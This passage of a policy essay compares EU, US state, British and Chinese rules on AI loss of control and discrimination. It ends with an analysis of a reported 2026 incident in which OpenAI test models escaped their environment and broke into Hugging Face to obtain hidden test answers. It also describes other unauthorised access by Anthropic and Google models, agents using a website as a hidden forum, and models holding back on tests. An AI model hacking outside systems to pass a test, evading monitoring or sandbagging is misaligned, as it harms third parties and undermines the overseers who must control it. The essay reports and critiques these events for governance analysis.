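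Civil-society groups objected mainly on legal grounds. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed to "fundamental rights" in Article 3(65) and discrimination in Recital 110. CDT thought that the drafters had interpreted the Act too narrowly by requiring a causal relationship. CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in the drafting, warned that the draft moved further from the spirit of the Act. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, protested that risks to fundamental rights were now in an appendix and voluntary to consider. The letter also raised concerns about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Neither had been among the five systemic risks listed in the second draft, but that draft would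 have committed the Code's signatories to considering them.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected on democratic grounds, arguing that a voluntary code should not narrow a text that Parliament and the member states had agreed on.

In its comments on the third draft (*EU AI Act*), Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, objected to the selected risks and wanted providers to focus on more immediate concerns. Little more than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that experts saw two of the selected risks in that event, loss of control and cyberattacks.

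Defenders of the change could reply that the Act's high-risk rules for hiring and credit, along with ordinary anti-discrimination law, already cover discrimination. An assessment by the model's developer might repeat work that others already have to do. No comparable second set of rules covers a developer that loses control of a model in its own laboratory, which is a real reason to treat the two risks differently.

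The reply leaves gaps, however. If a chatbot advised women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience, that advice might affect millions of people without falling under any of the high-risk uses. An employer that buys a screening tool may also have no access to the underlying model. And lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, which the drafters could not have known in March 2025, so the main AI-specific protection on which the reply relies will not apply until then.

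### What the final text restored

The final Code partly reversed this. When signatories compile possible systemic risks, they must now draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and illegal content. A provider can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not systemic, but it has to consider the question first. If it concludes that discrimination is systemic, it must go through the same analysis and decision as for loss of control, except that it may use criteria other than capability tiers where tiers don't suit the risk. This exception is sensible for discrimination, because a more capable model is not necessarily more biased.

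| Risk | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | On the optional list | Provider must consider it, and assess it fully if it finds it systemic |
| Privacy, abuse material and non-consensual images | Provider must consider them | On the optional list | Provider must consider them, and assess them fully if it finds them systemic |

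The definition of loss of control became broader between the second draft and the final version. The second draft referred to "powerful autonomous general-purpose AI" that people could not oversee and that might therefore threaten public safety or cause other systemic risks. The final definition doesn't mention autonomy or a threat to safety. A provider must assess loss of control even if it believes its model poses only a remote danger, whereas it can drop discrimination from its assessment after a first look.

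This difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the depth of an assessment is supposed to match the risk. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. Providers must consider where capabilities and adoption are heading, especially if the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. This helps to explain why the drafters could make loss of control compulsory without a record of past disasters, but not why they demoted discrimination, for which such a record exists.

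### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. The number of signatures overstates how many companies assess loss of control, because only a few signatories make models with systemic risk.

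Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) makes clear. In principle, Meta could propose a different way to assess loss of control, or argue that one of its models poses no such risk, but it would have to persuade the AI Office without relying on the Code. For companies that do sign, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

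### What the AI Office can enforce

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matches them to articles of the Act:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
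- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and obtain access to it.
- Under Article 93, it can order corrective measures.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider.

For large companies, the limit on fines is 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, a power its spokesman mentioned in September 2026 when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

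These powers mostly enforce a process. A provider that skips its assessment can break the law even if its model has done no harm, and reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office can use the same powers to ask about discrimination. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed "threats to fundamental rights" together with loss of control and the other three compulsory risks. Signatories of the Code must take account of what the AI Office tells them when they identify risks, so the Office could press them to examine discrimination more closely without changing the list of compulsory risks.

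On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Office has limited staff. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggests starting with cyber risks but doesn't want the office to neglect loss of control merely because there has been no visible "warning shot".

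National authorities will do much of the enforcement against discrimination once the duties on high-risk uses apply. The member states were supposed to name single points of contact for this work by 2 August 2025, but 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission that they had done so.

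## American state laws, bills to ban superintelligence, and other governments

EU lawmakers covered loss of control and discrimination in the same Act, while American states have mostly addressed them in separate laws. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on catastrophes that the most capable models might cause, and leave discrimination to other statutes. California's law, SB 53, came first and the other two follow it closely, so its definitions matter well beyond the state.

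### What California counts as a catastrophe

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by size. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

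- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Evading control means the same thing as active loss of control. The clause on unsupervised cyberattacks overlaps with it, because an agent that attacks a hospital's computers without being told to has probably also escaped someone's control.

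Passive loss of control mostly falls outside the definition. In the invented case of the benefits office, the software doesn't evade anyone, and the harm builds up over thousands of separate decisions. The invented market crash is excluded because the law doesn't count a fall in the value of equity as property damage. A trading program could therefore wipe $5 billion off share prices without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense. Discrimination isn't among the listed harms either, so a screening tool could wrongly reject a million applicants without meeting the definition.

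### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
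- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The clause on loss of control therefore requires death or injury, though one injured person is enough. The law doesn't define loss of control. If nobody is hurt, the developer has to report the event only if the damage exceeds $1 billion, which makes it a catastrophe under the law, or if the model used deception.

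As a result, the developer of the hypothetical model that copies itself to servers in several countries would not have to report the escape to the state, as long as the copies had hurt nobody and the model had not deceived anyone to get out. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting such an escape, whether or not anyone was hurt.

A narrow definition spares a small office from sorting through thousands of ignored commands and deleted files, and companies can easily tell whether someone has been injured. But the point of reporting is to learn before a disaster, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions. A definition that requires an injury leaves out most near misses in AI.

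### Duties, whistleblowers and penalties

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, publish basic information about each new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures its model weights and uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model.

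The duty most relevant to loss of control applies to models that the company uses internally. The framework must cover the risk that such a model circumvents oversight, and the company normally sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every three months. The law therefore covers at least part of the period before a model's release.

As under the EU Code, the company sets its own thresholds. The state can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the law does not let it reject a lax framework or block a release. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and only against a large developer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's limit is 3% of annual turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

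SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

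### SB 1047 and the veto

Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill a year earlier. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and would have required their developers to set up safety programmes before training began, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to report incidents that increased the risk of critical harm within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

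In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and said it would burden even basic functions of a large model.

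The second complaint is close to the critics' case for regulating uses instead of models. But neither complaint explains why Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and ignores the setting in which people use them. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of companies. SB 53 makes them disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, while SB 1047 would have made them take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

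After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) aimed to address substantial risks without giving up the technology's benefits. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law and as the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in another California Assembly analysis, would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to explain how they use third parties.

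### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and according to the accounting firm KPMG, negotiators designed the changes to align it with SB 53. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

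Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model escaping its developer's control, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, then amended | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
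| Training compute of a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No, dropped from a draft | No, removed from the version the legislature first passed | Every year |

The audit is the main novelty in Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as a safety audit of frontier models, but NYU Stern explains more exactly that the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework. A company whose framework allows the release of a model that sometimes evades monitoring could release one and still pass. The audit is useful for catching companies that break their promises, but it doesn't test whether the promises are good enough.

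The duties also start late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the framework and audit duties, a month after the EU's postponed rules on high-risk uses. Delay therefore affects rules on frontier AI safety as well as rules on discrimination.

### California's proposals of autumn 2026

By September 2026, Newsom had come round to some of what he had vetoed. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which the State of California published on 18 September, refers to AI agents that had defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including:

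- independent experts stationed inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for periodic audits
- independent verification of the companies' frameworks and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular independent checks that it works
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents, to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents"

The order specified that the wider definition should cover incidents that large developers had recently reported, which suggests the state doubted that the existing definition covered them. The governor could not have made the change alone, because only the legislature can amend SB 53. The law provides for yearly advice on updating its definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, but not its definition of critical safety incident.

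Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the kill switch had been part of SB 1047. It would help with a model running on its developer's own computers but not with copies on servers the developer cannot find, so it has to work before a model escapes. That makes the regular checks important, since a switch that stopped last year's model may not stop a more capable one.

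*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, appeared on 10 November, between the order and the agencies' answer. It explains SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws to build on. It relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose what they find, and on public bodies to check their claims.

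When nobody knows how large a danger is, a disclosure duty that places little burden on developers is easier to justify as proportionate than a ban. But this holds only if the disclosures include the most informative events, among them a model escaping without hurting anyone. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want stronger evaluation of models and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely and progress may accelerate sharply.

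The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out three main proposals. The state would set baseline standards rather than leaving them to the companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement.

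The cap differs most from SB 53 because it would limit what a company may build. Newsom's office justifies it partly by the danger that people lose track of how AI is developing and then lose control of it. That danger includes passive as well as active loss of control, since researchers could lose track of AI development without any model resisting them.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

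### The federal government

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and much of the federal debate has been about whether states may have their own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican House member, called it a violation of states' rights (Center for American Entrepreneurship, *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

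An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 seven months after the order. By July 2026, states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own.

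In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some Republicans in Congress disagree with him about oversight. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which lists seven loss-of-control behaviours, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models and would fine companies that refuse at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). The Senate referred the bill to a committee the day it was introduced in September 2025.

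### The bill to ban superintelligence

The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which treats what Trump wants to win as something nobody may build. It has four main parts:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has rules and a review process in place
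- a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would review companies' plans before development and approve models before public deployment
- a policy of seeking international agreements against superintelligence, backed by measures such as export controls

A person who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

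The sponsors say the pause would hold companies to their own commitments. They point out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each committed to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI. He thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should be playing such games, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

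Some people who worry about the same danger have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, presumably because developers elsewhere could continue. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and it would normally also need the signature of a president who wants to win the AI race.

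### How anyone could recognise a superintelligence

Under the sponsors' summary, a system is artificial superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

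Fortune and Roll Call describe the first test as covering AI that exceeds human cognition. The summary's wording would also cover AI that only matches human performance, which most people in the field call artificial general intelligence, so the permanent ban would begin one stage earlier than the bill's title suggests.

To apply the first test, a regulator would have to decide which humans to compare the system with. Current models outperform most people at mathematics, programming and many kinds of written work. If the standard is the average adult and a broad range means a few dozen such tasks, the ban would cover products that companies sell today. But if a system must outperform the best human expert in every field to be banned, one that is far more capable than any single person could still be legal because its poetry is mediocre.

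The regulator would then have to measure performance, and a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. The testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. A developer facing prison would also have a strong motive not to elicit its system's best performance. The phrase "easily modified" adds uncertainty, because modest extra training or better software around a model can raise its performance considerably.

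Proof that a company had built a superintelligence would also come too late to prevent it, because nobody can test a system before it exists. The problem is worst for the second definition, since nobody can run a test that lets an AI disempower humanity. In a criminal case, the defence could also argue that the definition is too vague to tell a developer what the law forbids. American courts sometimes strike down criminal statutes for this reason.

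The sponsors' bill partly addresses this problem by also banning systems with what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Testers can check for each of these separately, which is more workable than comparing a system with human cognition in general. But the characteristics are very broad unless the regulator adds thresholds. Almost any good chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, so a ban on the capacity to deceive could rule out most of the models now in use.

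Laws often set a vague standard that an agency then makes precise, and the new department could do this with a list of tests and pass marks. Reviewing companies' plans before development would also help with timing. But the department, rather than Congress, would then make most of the important decisions, including how capable a model may become.

### Britain and China

A British bill with similar aims, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, so this one's main effect is likely to be on the debate.

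China has dealt with loss of control mostly through guidance. The first edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, published a year later under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Neither edition is binding, and both also cover bias and discrimination.

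On discrimination, by contrast, China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. They require providers to take effective measures against it when they choose training data, design algorithms and offer services. In this respect, China's priorities were the opposite of those that critics see in Europe's Code of Practice.

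## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and whether the laws covered it

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They injured nobody, and the known damage was small, but the hack was an early test of the new laws on frontier AI. California's reporting duty did not cover it.

### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that the company had not released. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full abilities. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test.

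Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company also went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own.

California's attorney general later alleged in a complaint that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Booth inferred from Hugging Face's account that the agents had been working for an extended period before OpenAI noticed. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its coding platform but did not, by default, monitor models being evaluated. Safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had already noticed unusual communications during testing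 in May and let training continue, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

The models obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face later reported that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications its customers use.

Other companies have had similar incidents. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access while running internally. The company found out when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations over the summer. On 18 September, Google announced that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

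Three companies were affected, so carelessness at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. But most of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which the companies had asked their models to hack something, so they are weaker evidence about what the same models would do during ordinary work, such as writing a sales report.

### Loss of control or cheating

Observers told Booth the hack was the first real-world case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that the system had cheated but not gone rogue.

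Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepts part of this. Hobbhahn doesn't think the models developed malicious goals of their own, but considers "rogue" a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

Woodward's argument is a good reply to the claim that the models rebelled, but it is less convincing as evidence that OpenAI kept control. A system can pursue the goal it was given and still do things its operator would have stopped. In Yampolskiy's terms, implicit control failed, since an obedient system with some common sense would have treated a stranger's servers as outside the test. OpenAI also could not direct or stop the models while it didn't know where they were. If it could have stopped them as soon as it noticed, the fault was inadequate monitoring, which is easier to fix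 than a system that resists being switched off.

The hack would not count as loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It was a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. If the investigation and repairs cost $10 million, a figure invented for illustration, the hack would score 47, short of the 62 needed for bounded loss of control, let alone strict loss.

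Stix and colleagues work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's own laboratory, and the hack would not count as loss of control on their scale. This is consistent with Hobbhahn's warning, which is mostly about the future. Hobbhahn asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if OpenAI cannot contain one of this capability. The scale does not account for how much worse the same behaviour would have been inside a hospital or a power grid, which is Booth's concern.

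### Whether European law reaches a model under test

Whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the hack depends partly on the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models still in research or development. Writing in Huxiu, the legal commentator Zhang Ying reads this exclusion together with the Act's definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", and concludes that the duties to test models and report incidents are written for models already on the market, so it is debatable whether they cover one still in the laboratory.

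Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, is more certain. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission disagrees, though its statements are not entirely consistent. It told Soares that providers' obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. An unnamed official then told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

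The two statements are consistent if the duties apply both before and after an escape but the Commission enforces them only after one. That would be a weak way to prevent escapes, because a company with a badly sealed test environment would face no enforcement from the AI Office until a model got out, and by then the model might already have caused damage.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Some facts in July helped the regulators. Stokel-Walker describes only one of the two models as unreleased, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and the hack affected customers in the EU. The Act would be harder to apply if a model that no customer had used broke into a company with no European business. Even so, a developer would be unwise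 to rely on the exclusion. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but not about an earlier incident that came to light only in September. Independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI could not confirm the allegation and maintained that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no formal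 report. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law, because the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. That interpretation is defensible for RubyGems on the facts OpenAI admits, but much less so if the researchers are right about the attempted exploit.

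The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by covering near misses, which the Act doesn't mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code mentions them in three places. (The report in that title concerned the German website, and Euractiv's later article contradicts Hennis on whether OpenAI filed one.) A signatory must use information about near misses when it identifies risks, and a near miss can oblige it to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. But it doesn't have to send the AI Office an incident report for each one. A company could therefore learn from a harmless escape without regulators or rival laboratories ever hearing of it. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts also warned the Commission in October that many incidents may be going unreported.

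OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The Commission's requests to providers cover security, external evaluation and monitoring. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has said that security includes whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission has not concluded that either company violated the Act, and its enforcement powers began only after the hack.

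Compensation is a separate problem. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. That defence makes sense for a stolen car, but it would be odd if a laboratory could use its failure to contain a model as a defence against liability for that failure. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. The resulting gap is one reason for the renewed calls for legislation that Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

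### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California held that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The hack caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could have qualified only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

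Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that the California and New York laws set the bar so high that companies would report only the most grievous incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. "The law shouldn't give them a choice," Bores wrote. The amended act was not yet in force.

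Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, concluded that Newsom should have signed the original one, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. Wiener is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 would have required it even if no one was hurt. The bill's requirement for a shutdown switch would have helped less, because OpenAI could not have used the switch before noticing the escape.

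OpenAI told the public anyway, but according to California's complaint, it acknowledged more than 80 incidents to state investigators and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Most of the 80 may have been trivial. A reporting duty with a lower threshold than SB 53's would let the state check that without first having to open an investigation.

### Lawsuits under older laws

Laws other than SB 53 were also available. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's laws against unauthorised computer access and unfair business practices (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

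According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a California law that took effect in January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a case on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot argue in its defence that the models acted, not the company. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including its claim that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access knowingly or in wilful blindness.

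California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The civil penalties are modest, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count differently, but an order to change practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

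Fifteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They called on the company to stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### A practical concern or a security failure

People who already worried about loss of control saw the hack as a sign that the concern had become practical. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that laboratories had run such tests for years, and that the difference now was that the models were more capable. Saxe expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads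 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea.

Others saw a failure of ordinary security. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems used in nuclear plants, pointed out that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test was poorly isolated and poorly monitored. If they are right, the remedy is better engineering, backed by the lawsuits any careless company might face.

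The lawsuits partly support this view, because neither plaintiff has to prove that "loss of control" occurred in any technical sense. But LASST relies on a statute written specifically for AI, so older law was not quite enough. Lawsuits also depend on someone discovering the incident and choosing to sue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of publicly pursuing the company, and outsiders had to uncover the RubyGems incident.

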